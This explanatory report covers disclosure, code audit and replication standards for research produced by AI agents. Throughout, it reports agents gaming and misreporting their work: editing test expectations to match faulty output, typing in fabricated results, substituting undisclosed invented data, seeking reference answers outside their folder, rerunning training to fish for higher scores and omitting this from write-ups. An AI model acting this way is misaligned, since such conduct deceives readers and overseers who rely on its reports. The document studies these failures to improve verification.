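# Reporting standards for research results produced by AI systems: disclosure, code audit and replication

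## What is an unaudited AI result?

Reporting standards for research require researchers to tell readers where their data came from, how they analysed it and where to find the code. Most of these standards date from a time when a person wrote the analysis and could answer questions about it. That is no longer the case when an *AI research agent* does the work. Such an agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that plans and carries out research steps by writing code, running it and reporting the outcome. Some agents handle a single stage of a study, while others go all the way from idea to manuscript. *FARS* (2026) describes a fully automated system that generated 166 papers in one deployment.

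An *unaudited result* is one whose code no one independent of the agent has read or run. Many unaudited results may well be correct, but a reader who has only the agent's report cannot tell which.

Research can be automated and still leave a record to audit. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), gives the example of the "Robot Scientist" programme, which automated experiments in yeast genomics two decades ago and logged its hypotheses and their origins in machine-readable form. A mathematical proof can be checked without such a record if an agent writes it in a formal language, because a proof assistant (a program that checks every logical step) accepts or rejects it regardless of who wrote it. Ordinary data analysis has no such checker, and a script that computes the wrong quantity can still run without an error.

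### From the question to the published number

In an invented example, a company wants to know which of two classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, better separates spam from ordinary email. Classifier A counts keywords, and classifier B is a small neural network. An employee gives the question to an AI agent and hours later receives a four-page report. Its main finding is that B labelled 91.2% of 1,000 test messages correctly, compared with 88.0% for A.

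Before it wrote any code, the agent had to choose the test messages and decide what would count as a correct answer. The report shows the choices it made but not the alternatives it passed over, and such choices can decide the outcome. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same US health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both had to use defensible methods, but they could vary details such as the sample and the statistical adjustments. The first agent found a small, statistically significant association (p = 0.0006), and the second found essentially none (p = 0.855). This was a toy experiment, and each agent delivered what its prompt asked for, but someone who read only one analysis would have seen no sign that the other was possible.

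Next the agent writes the script. The reader gets a description of it in English, which may not match what the script does. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer whose software kept failing because database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist when needed. But the code discarded every instruction it received, because each one began with a comment, so it created no tables. The programmer found out after restarting the server and getting the same errors.

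The agent then runs the script in its own *environment*, meaning the machine, files, software and credentials it used to produce the result. A leftover file from an earlier attempt may supply half the data. The agent may also have access to the answers. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) reports that in some preliminary runs on engineering problems, agents tried to find the reference solutions outside their assigned folder, and the researchers had to isolate them. A finished report might not reveal that such files were there.

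The agent may have run the comparison once, or it may have run it forty times with different settings and kept the best result, which this report calls *selection from many runs*. The *execution log*, the record of the commands an agent ran, their outputs and its intermediate decisions, would show which happened if the reader had it. The log would also help the reader check where a reported number came from. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traced numbers in agent-written papers back to the agents' files and found real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. Finding 91.2% somewhere in the spam agent's folder is therefore not enough to show that it is B's accuracy on the test messages.

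Several of these steps can go wrong in one project. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), an empirical study of AI scientist systems, documents four failures at different steps: badly chosen benchmarks, data leakage (test material that reaches the system before the test), misused metrics, and selection of results after seeing them.

Last, the agent writes a report. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that people can question a human analyst about a report, whereas readers of an agent's report often never see the code, logs or intermediate files. The next reader may also be another agent, which picks up the work in a new session and takes the report as fact.

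### Why good writing is weak evidence

Polished prose used to be some evidence of good work. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) studied manuscripts in three repositories and found that, among papers written without AI help, those with more complex language were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed venue, a rough proxy for quality. This link did not hold among papers written with AI help, where complex language often hid weak contributions, because a language model can write a competent methods section whether or not the experiment took place as described.

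Specific detail is sometimes more reassuring than style, but a reader who asks for evidence can receive details that are true and still fail to support the claim. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" on a live service. The health check had passed, but it had checked the previous version of the software; the new one had not started. In another, the agent merged the requested changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong place.

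### Why the agent's own checks are not independent

Agents often state that they have verified their work, but they may have checked very little. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) sets a sensible minimum for verification. After producing the work, the agent must obtain outside evidence that the work meets at least one requirement, for instance by running a test or executing the program on a concrete input. Remarking that the code "looks correct" is not enough, and a narrow check verifies only the property it covers.

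Checks that meet this standard can still miss the error, because the same agent wrote both the code and the test. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 attempts in which agents submitted code that failed an outside evaluation. The tasks came from finite element analysis, a method for calculating how structures deform by dividing them into small pieces. On one task, the model Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the misreading in both its code and its test's expected result. The code passed that test but failed four of the five outside checks. On another task, Kimi K3's test had the correct expected value, but when the program's output differed, the model replaced that value with a calculation that matched the faulty output. GPT-5.6 Luna allowed a margin of error larger than the quantity it was measuring, so an answer of zero would have passed. In another case, Luna tested its code properly,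 then changed it and submitted the new version without testing it.

The first of these cases is the hardest for an author to guard against alone, because more tests by the same author do not help if every test inherits the same mistake. A separate tester can help. In an exploratory experiment, Hamdi and colleagues had one model write a program while a second, which could run the program but not read its source, wrote tests from the task description. An early version of the program matched a known exact solution to about ten decimal places, but the tester found failures when it tried other loads and shapes. These failures eventually led the first model to a wrong derivative that its own checks had missed.

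### Re-running, code audit and replication

The spam comparison shows how the three main kinds of outside check differ. B gives no label when its confidence is low, and it left 50 of the 1,000 messages unlabelled. Suppose the agent's script wrongly leaves out those 50 when it computes B's accuracy. B labelled 866 of the other 950 correctly, so the script reports an accuracy of 91.2%.

*Re-running* means executing the original code on the original data in a clean environment that the agent did not set up. A colleague copies the script and the messages to a fresh machine, installs the required software and runs the script, which outputs 91.2% and 88.0%. The colleague now knows that the script produces these numbers and that they did not depend on a stray file on the agent's machine. The flaw remains, however, and even a script that only printed "91.2" would pass this check.

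*Code audit* means reading the code line by line to check that it does what the report says. Here the colleague finds the line that skips the unlabelled messages. Over all 1,000 messages, B's accuracy is 86.6% (866 correct), which is lower than A's. Whether a missing label should count as an error is debatable, but the report presented B's score as a score on 1,000 messages when the script had computed it on 950. The audit cannot show whether A would also be more accurate on next year's email.

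*Replication* means testing the claim again with new data or a separately written implementation. A second team, which has never opened the script, collects 1,000 new messages and writes its own scoring program that counts a missing label as wrong. It gets 87.1% for A and 85.9% for B. This casts doubt on the original claim, but the team cannot tell from these figures whether the first script had a bug or the new messages were different. Replication can also fail when the code is sound. Even if B had truly scored 91.2%, its advantage might have come from some peculiarity of the first 1,000 messages, which re-running or auditing the script would not necessarily have exposed.

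### Reproducibility, replicability and the ACM badges

Scientists have older words for some of this, but they disagree on what the words mean. Barba (2018) catalogued how different fields use "reproduce" and "replicate" and found that some make no distinction, while among those that do, what one field calls reproduction another calls replication.

Two sets of definitions matter most for computational work. The first comes from the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). It defines *reproducibility* as getting consistent results from the same input data, with the same code, methods and computational steps, under the same conditions of analysis. *Replicability* means getting consistent results across studies that address the same scientific question, "each of which has obtained its own data". The National Academies expect reproduced output to match almost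 digit for digit in many cases. Replication is a matter of degree, since even careful measurements differ somewhat.

The second set of terms comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists that awards badges to papers whose materials or results have passed a review. Its 2016 definitions were the reverse of those the National Academies later chose, and ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped them. "Results Reproduced" now means that a different team obtained the same result using the authors' own artifacts (their code, data and other materials). "Results Replicated" means that a different team did so using artifacts it developed "completely independently". Badges issued up to 14 May 2020 keep the old meanings, so a "replicated" badge from 2019 corresponds to a "reproduced" badge today.

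The swap brought the two vocabularies close together, but they still diverge in places:

| What someone does | National Academies (2019) | ACM since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| A different team runs the original code on the original data | Reproducibility | Results Reproduced |
| A different team collects new data and writes new code | Replicability | Results Replicated |
| The original team repeats the study with new data | Replicability | Neither: ACM requires a different team |
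| A different team writes new code for the original data | Neither: the code is new and the data are not | Unclear: the team still depends on the authors' data |
| Someone reads the code line by line | No separate term | No separate term |

The case in the fourth row is common in research on AI, where a test set may be fixed and the doubt is about the program. The definition of replication used here accepts new data *or* a separately written implementation, so it includes this case and is wider than the National Academies' term.

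The last row shows the more serious gap. An author could earn either label even if no one had read the script that skips 50 messages. Some badge rules do encourage reading the code. CAIS's *Badges*, the rules of one ACM conference, requires documentation for the scripts so that researchers can make sure they match the claims, because "merely producing the right output is not enough". But the same rules limit an evaluator's active time to a few minutes, too little to audit a substantial program, unless a problem calls for in-depth debugging.

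### What "independent" can mean

A checker can differ from the agent in several ways, and each removes a different source of error. Using a different *machine* removes the effects of leftover files, saved credentials and unrecorded settings, but not mistakes in the code. Writing different *code* can avoid a programming error, though two programs written from the same ambiguous sentence may contain the same misreading. A different *person* brings new knowledge and may ask why the script skips anything at all, but this helps less if they work only from the agent's summary. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in three reports whose agreement added no evidence because all three were based on one failed attempt.

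A different *model* is the easiest of these to arrange and the hardest to assess. The case for using one is that models are worse at catching their own mistakes. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), most models failed to correct errors in their own output that they did correct when the errors came from outside. Adding the word "Wait" after the faulty text removed most of the gap, which suggests that the models were often able to find the error but did not check for it. Starting a new session, which hides the earlier conversation from the reviewer, does not fully solve the problem. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, each in a fresh session and without knowing which model had written the answer. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when the answer was the model's own, by a factor of between 2.3 and 8.5,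 though judging these answers is very different from reviewing research code.

There is less evidence on code and documents. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 software artifacts generated by one model and compared pairs of reviews. Pairing a review by the original model in a fresh session with one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh-session reviews by the original model. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come as much from the outside reviewer's ability as from its being a different model. Song also could not verify the records of the original model's reviews and excluded one run of doubtful origin.

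Different models don't fail independently either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they tend to give the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among more accurate models and models from the same developer. A second model that approves the spam script may have made the same assumption about the 50 missing labels as the first.

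## How do unaudited results go wrong, and how often?

The failures described so far are single cases, so they give little indication of how common such failures are. Estimating a rate requires checking the numbers in a whole set of agent-written papers against the code. Chen, Zhao and colleagues did this in *FABSCORE* for 144 AI-generated papers that came with code. They extracted 6,978 claims, counting each numerical result or figure label as one claim, and could confirm half of them.

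They call a claim *fabricated* when it does not match what the code does or outputs, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. The cause may be a shortcut, a bug or a number copied from the wrong place.

### Three kinds of fabrication

FabScore is itself an AI agent. It lists the claims in a paper, then reads the code and any saved logs for evidence that supports or contradicts each one. If that evidence is inconclusive, it runs the experiment. It counts a claim as verified if the evidence supports it, and as unverifiable if the relevant code is missing or there is too little evidence. Some claims are unverifiable only because the experiment takes too long to run.

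In *data fabrication*, the paper describes one set of input data and the code uses another. For example, a paper at Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI system as main author, reported that its method for finding anomalies in networks beat existing methods by 15–30% on real datasets. Its repository contained no such comparison. The scores for "Our Method" were fixed numbers typed into the code, and a comment there read "For demonstration, creating synthetic data".

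In *experiment fabrication*, the code does not carry out the procedure the paper describes. Another Agents4Science paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, defined as the share of attempts that reached the goal within a step limit. The evaluation script added random noise to a fixed value of 0.85 instead of computing that share, so re-running it would not expose the problem.

In *result fabrication*, the number in the paper differs from the number the code produced. For example, a table in a paper by FARS, the automated system mentioned earlier, reported a difference of about 10 percentage points, but the results file recorded 2.2.

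A claim can fail in more than one of these ways. The anomaly-detection claim, for example, used both invented data and typed-in scores. FabScore labels such a claim by its earliest failure, in the order data, experiment, result.

Of all the claims, 50.0% were verified, 28.8% were unverifiable and 21.2% were fabricated. Most of the fabrication was experiment fabrication (16.8% of all claims), followed by result fabrication (3.0%) and data fabrication (1.4%).

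Chen and colleagues also had a language model sort the fabrications by cause. In 44.6% of the experiment fabrications, a typed-in or simulated value replaced part of the experiment. Another 24.0% came from a wrongly implemented formula or metric, and 18.8% from steps that ran differently from the description. Ordinary bugs accounted for only 3.5%. The researchers suspect that many ideas were too complex for the agents to implement, so they took shortcuts. Missing data seems to have led to shortcuts too, since mock data accounted for almost two thirds of the data fabrications.

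By contrast, 85.9% of the result fabrications contradicted logs or files the agent had already saved. A reader with those files could find most of these errors by comparing the reported numbers with the saved ones, without running anything.

### How reliable the count is

Six people with experience in AI research checked the fabrications FabScore flagged in 30 of the papers. When FabScore used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it flagged 144 fabrications in these papers, and they confirmed 142. They agreed with its category for 119 of those. False positives are therefore rare, though the split between the three categories is less certain.

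The 21.2% figure comes from Claude Code alone and is probably too low. The experts did not look for fabrications that FabScore had missed, but some indirect evidence suggests it missed many. Chen and colleagues also tried OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with GPT-5.4 on the same 30 papers. Codex made more false accusations, but the experts confirmed 270 of its 337 accusations, almost twice as many as for Claude Code. Some of that gap may be because the two agents divided the papers into claims differently.

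Excluding the claims that FabScore could not verify, about 30% were fabricated. The sample contained only papers with code, so it cannot show how often results go wrong in papers without code.

### Rates by source

The overall rate averages over very different sources:

| Source | Models that wrote the papers | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with at least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
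| The AI Scientist (2024), 30 papers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek Coder, Llama 3.1 405B | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025), 30 papers | o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science (2025), 27 accepted papers | Not listed | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science (2025), 27 rejected papers | Not listed | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
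| FARS (2026), 30 papers | Not listed | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

In the accepted Agents4Science papers, 11.7% of all claims were fabricated, but FabScore could not decide another 68.5%. Among the claims it could decide, 37% were fabricated. Sixteen of the 27 accepted papers contained at least one fabrication, although people had been involved in the work and the papers had passed review.

The figures in the last column depend partly on how many claims each paper makes, because a paper with more claims has more chances to contain a false one. The accepted Agents4Science papers averaged about 90 claims each and the MLR-Agent papers about 18. This helps explain why more of the accepted papers contained a fabrication even though a much smaller share of their claims were fabricated.

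FARS, the newest system, has by far the lowest fabrication rate, with about five fabricated claims in three papers. Chen and colleagues suggest that it benefits from more advanced models and from dividing the work among several agents. But newer systems do not always fabricate less. The AI Scientist, from 2024, had a much lower rate than MLR-Agent, which came a year later and used newer models. The AI Scientist worked from code templates and fixed datasets, so it had less to build and no need to invent data, and FabScore found no data fabrication in its papers. The amount of a study that an agent must build from scratch may matter as much as the model it uses.

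### Undisclosed datasets

FabScore checks whether a paper matches its code. To learn whether agents also use bad procedures, researchers need a task for which they already know what a good procedure would produce. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah built such a task for *The More You Automate, the Less You See* and tested two open-source systems on it, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They kept the default models, except that they replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with OpenAI's o3-mini for writing code in The AI Scientist v2.

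Each item in the task is a row of coloured shapes, labelled "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule. For example, a row might be accepted only if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth symbol is red. The systems had to develop a method that learns to predict the label from examples. Because the researchers invented the task, the models could not have memorised the answers from their training data.

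In one test for data leakage during training, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels without telling the systems. A program that has learned the rule perfectly will be marked wrong on every flipped label, so it can score only about 80% or 70%. A score well above that limit would suggest that the system had seen the test labels.

Each system did the task 20 times, and neither used the test data during training. The AI Scientist v2 still reported 100% accuracy in three runs and 97.48% in a fourth. Luo and colleagues attributed these scores to the system replacing the full dataset it was given with a subsample or a dataset it had made up. It did this in five runs, including these four, and the final papers sometimes didn't mention it.

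Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and did not disclose it in either paper. In one run, it used part of the dataset and scored 71.0%, just over the ceiling of 70%. In the other, it invented a dataset and recorded faster training or prototyping as the reason in its log. That run scored 66.0%, an ordinary result that would have given a reader of the paper no reason for suspicion.

### Arbitrary choices of benchmark and metric

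The same researchers tested whether the systems chose benchmarks that made their methods look good. They gave the systems a randomly ordered list of 20 datasets, ranging from easy to extremely hard, and asked them to choose four. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice.

The AI Scientist v2 chose datasets about evenly across the difficulty levels when it was given only their names. When the researchers also listed the best known score on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18.0% to 47.1%. It may have selected for high scores rather than easy tasks, but readers would see more results on easy benchmarks either way.

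The researchers defined two versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. They then corrupted the test labels to lower one version, so the systems could report only the better one.

They found no evidence that either system did this deliberately. When the prompt listed the shape version first, Agent Laboratory reported only that version in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was less flattering. When the colour version came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs and only the shape version in the other three. The shape version was more flattering in those three runs, but three runs are too few to show a pattern. The AI Scientist v2 used neither version in 16 of 40 runs and reported another measure, such as the training loss (a measure of error on the training data).

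These choices can still mislead readers. If the order of words in a prompt determines which metric appears in a paper, the reader learns nothing from the agent's choice, even though the paper will usually give a reason for it.

### Selection by test score

The clearest fault Luo and colleagues found was in how the systems decide which experiment to continue or report. Both systems run several experiments and use a language model to judge which is best. A careful researcher makes this choice with separate validation data and uses the test data once, at the end. In both systems, however, the model making this choice had access to the test scores.

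To find out whether that mattered, the researchers gave the judge five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores and left everything else alone, so the candidate with the best validation score now had the worst test score. A judge that ignored the test scores would have made the same choices as before.

In 200 trials with the original scores, The AI Scientist v2 chose the top candidate 82.0% of the time and never chose the bottom one. After the reversal of the scores, it chose the originally top candidate 31.5% of the time and the originally bottom one 49.0%. Agent Laboratory's choices changed less. It chose the originally top candidate 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% after, and the originally bottom one 1.0% of the time before and 10.0% after.

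Choosing the version with the best test score inflates the reported result even when every score is correct. Suppose an agent tries forty versions of a spam filter, each with a true accuracy of 88%, and scores each on its own random sample of 1,000 messages. The scores will typically differ from 88% by about one percentage point by chance, and the best of the forty will average about 90.2%. The agent can report that score with working code and a matching log, but the filter will still be right only 88% of the time on new email. If all forty versions are scored on the same 1,000 messages, the inflation is usually smaller because they tend to make the same mistakes, but it does not disappear.

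### Searching for a significant result

In statistics, the same problem appears as *specification search*, in which an analyst tries different samples, variables or models and reports the one that gives the desired result. The vitamin D example in the previous section showed how far two defensible analyses can diverge. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often agents report an effect where none exists.

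In one experiment, researchers simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked four frontier agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". An analyst who fixed a single test in advance would get a statistically significant result (p ≤ 0.05) about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time, and the highest rate among the four agents was 98%. An analyst would need to run about 15 independent tests on such data to have a 54% chance of at least one significant result, and about 41 to have an 88% chance.

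The prompt encourages this behaviour, so we shouldn't expect the same error rates when a researcher specifies the analysis exactly. But many people give agents open-ended requests, and agents are already widely used. Gunsilius and colleagues cite a survey from February and March 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, said they regularly used coding agents.

The behaviour also varied between models on real data. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents the data from Card and Krueger's 1994 study of the minimum wage and asked for the most statistically compelling result. They then reset the agents and reran them on subsamples to see whether each would choose the same analysis when its result looked weaker. Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to one analysis throughout. GPT-6.1-Sol was almost twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable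 as when it did not.

That ratio also shows how misleading a p-value can be. When there is no effect, a valid test gives a p-value below 0.03 in 3% of datasets. If an agent is twice as likely to report the test on those datasets as on datasets in general, then 6% of the tests it reports will have a p-value below 0.03. The corrected p-value is therefore 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Gunsilius and colleagues use this reasoning to correct agents' results, and in their simulations the correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5%.

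Agents' statements about selection are a poor substitute for such a correction. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it chose an analysis 2.42 times as often when its result was significant. Some agents also adjusted their p-values for the number of tests they had run, but this did not solve the problem because they had looked at the data before deciding which tests to count.

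*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (June 2026) found a much smaller change in results. Researchers gave Claude Code and Codex a hypothesis and told them to search among defensible approaches for the result that best fitted it. They compared 20 runs of each agent under this instruction with runs without it. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for Claude Code and from 23.4% to 24.7% for Codex. The uncertainty ranges overlapped in both cases, so neither rise is good evidence of a real change.

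The conclusion Claude Code drew from the estimates did change. In one run, it relaxed its threshold for a significant result and relied on an estimate with a p-value of 0.10. This would have misled a reader who looked only at the conclusion, though one who checked the estimates might have noticed.

The agents in the two studies had different tasks, which may explain much of the difference in results. Those in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* had to defend a given hypothesis, whereas those of Gunsilius and colleagues could pick any effect in the dataset, which makes a significant result much easier to find.

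### Overstated success on an open research problem

All of these tests used finished papers or fairly small tasks. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported on a larger task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were given a real research problem, which was to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access.

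The researchers compared the two agents' results with *Self-Distillation Policy Optimization* (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had introduced SDPO in a recent paper, which neither agent had seen. The comparison measured how much of SDPO's improvement over a strong existing method the agents could match.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the improvement. But its method made training much slower, and part of its gain came from steps outside the task. After Owen and Bye adjusted for both, 15% remained, which Sol seems to have achieved by copying older methods it had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

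The agents' write-ups made the results look better than they were. Both agents struggled to make progress, then repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a higher score. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would falsely inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeat runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned these runs only in passing and only for some of the metrics, and Sol's write-up did not mention its own repeat runs. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

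The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They explained at length mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged earlier work that the agents had drawn on. Few of their statements were false, so a reader could have checked each sentence and still believed that the agent had discovered something useful.

Epoch AI then tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. This made the task easier, but neither fully solved it. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the code it had been given for "SDPO", but its write-up did not mention SDPO or any other earlier work. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. The change it presented as its main innovation contributed little to its score.

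This evidence covers one research problem and a handful of models, so it can't show how often unaudited results go wrong. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a separate test in which agents given the research questions from two unpublished AI papers also fell short on open-ended research. It also reports that agents make more progress on tasks where success is easy to verify.

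### Whether newer models do better

Most of the measured rates come from models that are now old. The AI Scientist papers in the FabScore sample used models from 2024, MLR-Agent used models from 2025, and the systems that Luo and colleagues tested used models from the same period. MLR-Agent's 50.9% is therefore not a reliable estimate for reports written by current agents.

The best evidence of improvement is FARS's low fabrication rate. Better models plausibly write code that does what they say it does, and copy numbers correctly, more often. However, FARS is only one system, and its design changed along with its models, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the models.

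The newest evidence on selection and overstatement is less encouraging. Gunsilius and colleagues found that models from late 2026 still reported significant effects in data that contained none. The agents in Epoch AI's test, also recent, repeated runs until the score rose. Both faults can occur even when the paper matches the code. An agent that reports the best of forty runs and copies the number correctly has fabricated nothing by FabScore's definition, so fabrication rates could keep falling while selection and overstatement remained as common as before.

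## What should a report of AI-produced results disclose?

In Epoch AI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol repeated its training runs until the score rose. The write-up left out the repeats, so only the transcripts revealed them. Many journals and conferences now ask authors to disclose how they used AI, but a typical statement would not have told Sol's readers about the repeats. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) examined 13,867 disclosure statements from two computer science conferences and found that authors most often disclosed using AI to polish text and edit code.

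### Text, result and human checks

A statement about AI use can disclose that AI wrote the text, that AI produced the result, or what a person checked. None of these implies the others. For example, a researcher may run an experiment by hand and use a language model to improve the English, or an AI agent may run the experiment and a person may write it up.

In the spam comparison, the sentence "We used an AI tool to draft this report" would be true whether the employee had read every line of the script or had never opened it. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) describes a real case from SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. One team told the reviewers that language models had generated its entire submission and that no one on the team had read it. "AI wrote this paper" would have been an accurate disclosure for that submission, but also for one whose authors had checked every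 proof.

Readers learn from a declaration of responsibility who answers for errors, but not whether anyone looked for them. The researchers whom Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed expected authors to declare responsibility for AI-assisted work, but 98% of the statements at the EMNLP 2025 conference and 77% at ICLR 2026 included no such declaration.

In *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research*, slides for a conference session in May 2026, Weaver, Perkins and Seghers rank the claims an author can make. The weakest is "I take responsibility". The stronger claims are that the author inspected the output, audited the process and evidence, and reproduced or cross-checked the result. They suggest that a disclosure should cover what the AI did, what humans checked and what nobody could check, such as actions the agent did not log.

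### A checklist for agent-run research

Ding and colleagues drew up a checklist that ties each disclosure to a fault it could expose. They checked the papers and public materials of 24 automated research systems, all but two from 2023 or later, and counted how many met each of five items on the list. They also proposed three items that they did not measure.

| What to disclose | Fault it targets | Minimum evidence | Systems that met it |
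|---|---|---|---|
| Points of human involvement | Hidden human labour | A list of those points | 21 of 24 (88%) |
| Code | A run that others cannot reproduce | A repository that runs | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Number of attempts and how the authors chose among them | Selection from many runs | The number and the rule | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Seeds or execution logs | A run that others cannot reproduce | Files that allow a re-run | 9 of 24 (38%) |
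| How the system checked that its idea was new | Exaggerated novelty | The method, plus a check of a sample | 9 of 24 (38%) |
| Source and strength of baselines | A comparison with a weak rival | The source and the effort spent on tuning | Not measured |
| Independence of the reviewer | A system that approves its own work | An evaluator other than the generator | Not measured |
| Hypotheses registered in advance | Biased choice of problem | A timestamped registration | Not measured |

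A *seed* is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. A second run with the same seed makes the same random choices. A *baseline* is an existing method that the new one has to beat.

The 83% for code is probably too high. Ding and colleagues say that a link to a repository is enough only if the repository includes the environment, scripts and data needed to re-run the result, but they did not test whether the repositories they counted would run.

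The figure for seeds and logs is also generous. They say a useful log lets a reader reconstruct the run from its seed, prompts, tool calls, model and outputs, and that a screenshot or a few selected excerpts are not enough. Their full table lists both seeds and logs for only two systems. This is a serious gap because a reader would find repeated runs like Sol's in the logs.

Disclosing the number of attempts takes one sentence, and readers then know to discount the best score. Ding and colleagues list selection as a plausible risk rather than a documented fault, but the experiments by Luo and colleagues and by Gunsilius and colleagues, described above, show that agents do select results.

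A novelty check would have helped with the Epoch AI write-ups, which barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Authors should name the literature they searched and have someone independent verify a sample, since a model's own assessment that its idea is new is weak evidence. None of the 24 systems came with independent evidence that its novelty check worked.

Human involvement is the item disclosed most often, but it may be the least informative. The three systems with no such disclosure run without human input once started, so there were no points of human involvement to list. In 12 of the other 21, people only supplied inputs such as a topic, a template or a baseline. In the remaining nine, someone also approved individual steps. Choosing a topic is a real contribution, but knowing that a person chose it doesn't help the reader judge whether the result is correct.

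The checklist has no item on whether a person read the code. A team could release its code and logs, count its attempts, register its hypotheses and have a different model review the paper without anyone auditing the result. The checklist makes an audit possible, but authors would have to state separately whether one took place.

The rates are rough. One person did the coding, and a second recoded ten of the systems on four of the measures. The two agreed 90% of the time on which materials a system had released, but only 60% on novelty checks and on selection. The second coder worked from abstracts, which rarely mention such details, so the disagreement may come from missing information rather than unclear categories. Ding and colleagues treat the rates for novelty checks and selection as indicating only direction. The rates also describe papers that present research systems, so they cannot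 show how often the reports those systems write disclose the same things.

### The proposed global standard

The World Conferences on Research Integrity, a series of international meetings, is developing a standard for disclosing AI use in research articles, with support from the International Science Council and bodies representing publishers and editors. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) sets out the proposals for the second of three consultations.

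Under the proposed threshold, authors should disclose AI use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise substantively influences the research or its reporting. To decide, they should ask whether a reviewer or reader in their field would reasonably need to know about it. Minor uses can add up to a substantive one, and authors should disclose substantive use even if they check the output afterwards. Using an AI research agent easily exceeds this threshold. Spellchecking and polishing generally fall below it, so the standard would exempt one of the uses that authors now disclose most often.

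Authors would describe their use of AI with 18 categories of research task, such as hypothesis development, quantitative data analysis and drafting text. One category covers generating, refining and auditing code. This is awkward for agent-run research because a paper whose code an agent wrote would get the same label as one whose handwritten code an agent had checked. The authors would have to explain the difference in prose.

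The proposal goes further than Ding and colleagues on human checks. Its sample statements range from the generic ("The authors reviewed and edited all AI-generated content") to the specific, such as one in which a named author re-runs every analysis with established scripts and validates the results against the raw data, and another cross-checks the AI-assisted interpretations against earlier studies. Readers can judge checks described in this detail, and a colleague could repeat them, whereas the generic statement could cover anything from a quick look at the abstract to an afternoon with the code.

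It is undecided whether the standard will require such detail. The consultation covered which checks authors should report, whether they should state what they could not verify, and whether they should say if they kept logs. In July 2026, Weaver, Seghers and colleagues expected to refine a draft, which they call the "Vancouver Standard", between late 2026 and early 2027. For now, it would apply only to peer-reviewed articles, so it would not cover an internal company report like the one on spam.

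### Levels of automation and the duties of authors

The University of Rochester's *Guidelines for Transparency of GenAI Use in Research* (2026) match the amount of disclosure to how much of a task the AI did, which they divide into four levels. For coding, checking syntax counts as minimal automation, looking for possible bugs as low, and restructuring code or adding a small feature as moderate. Agent-based systems count as high.

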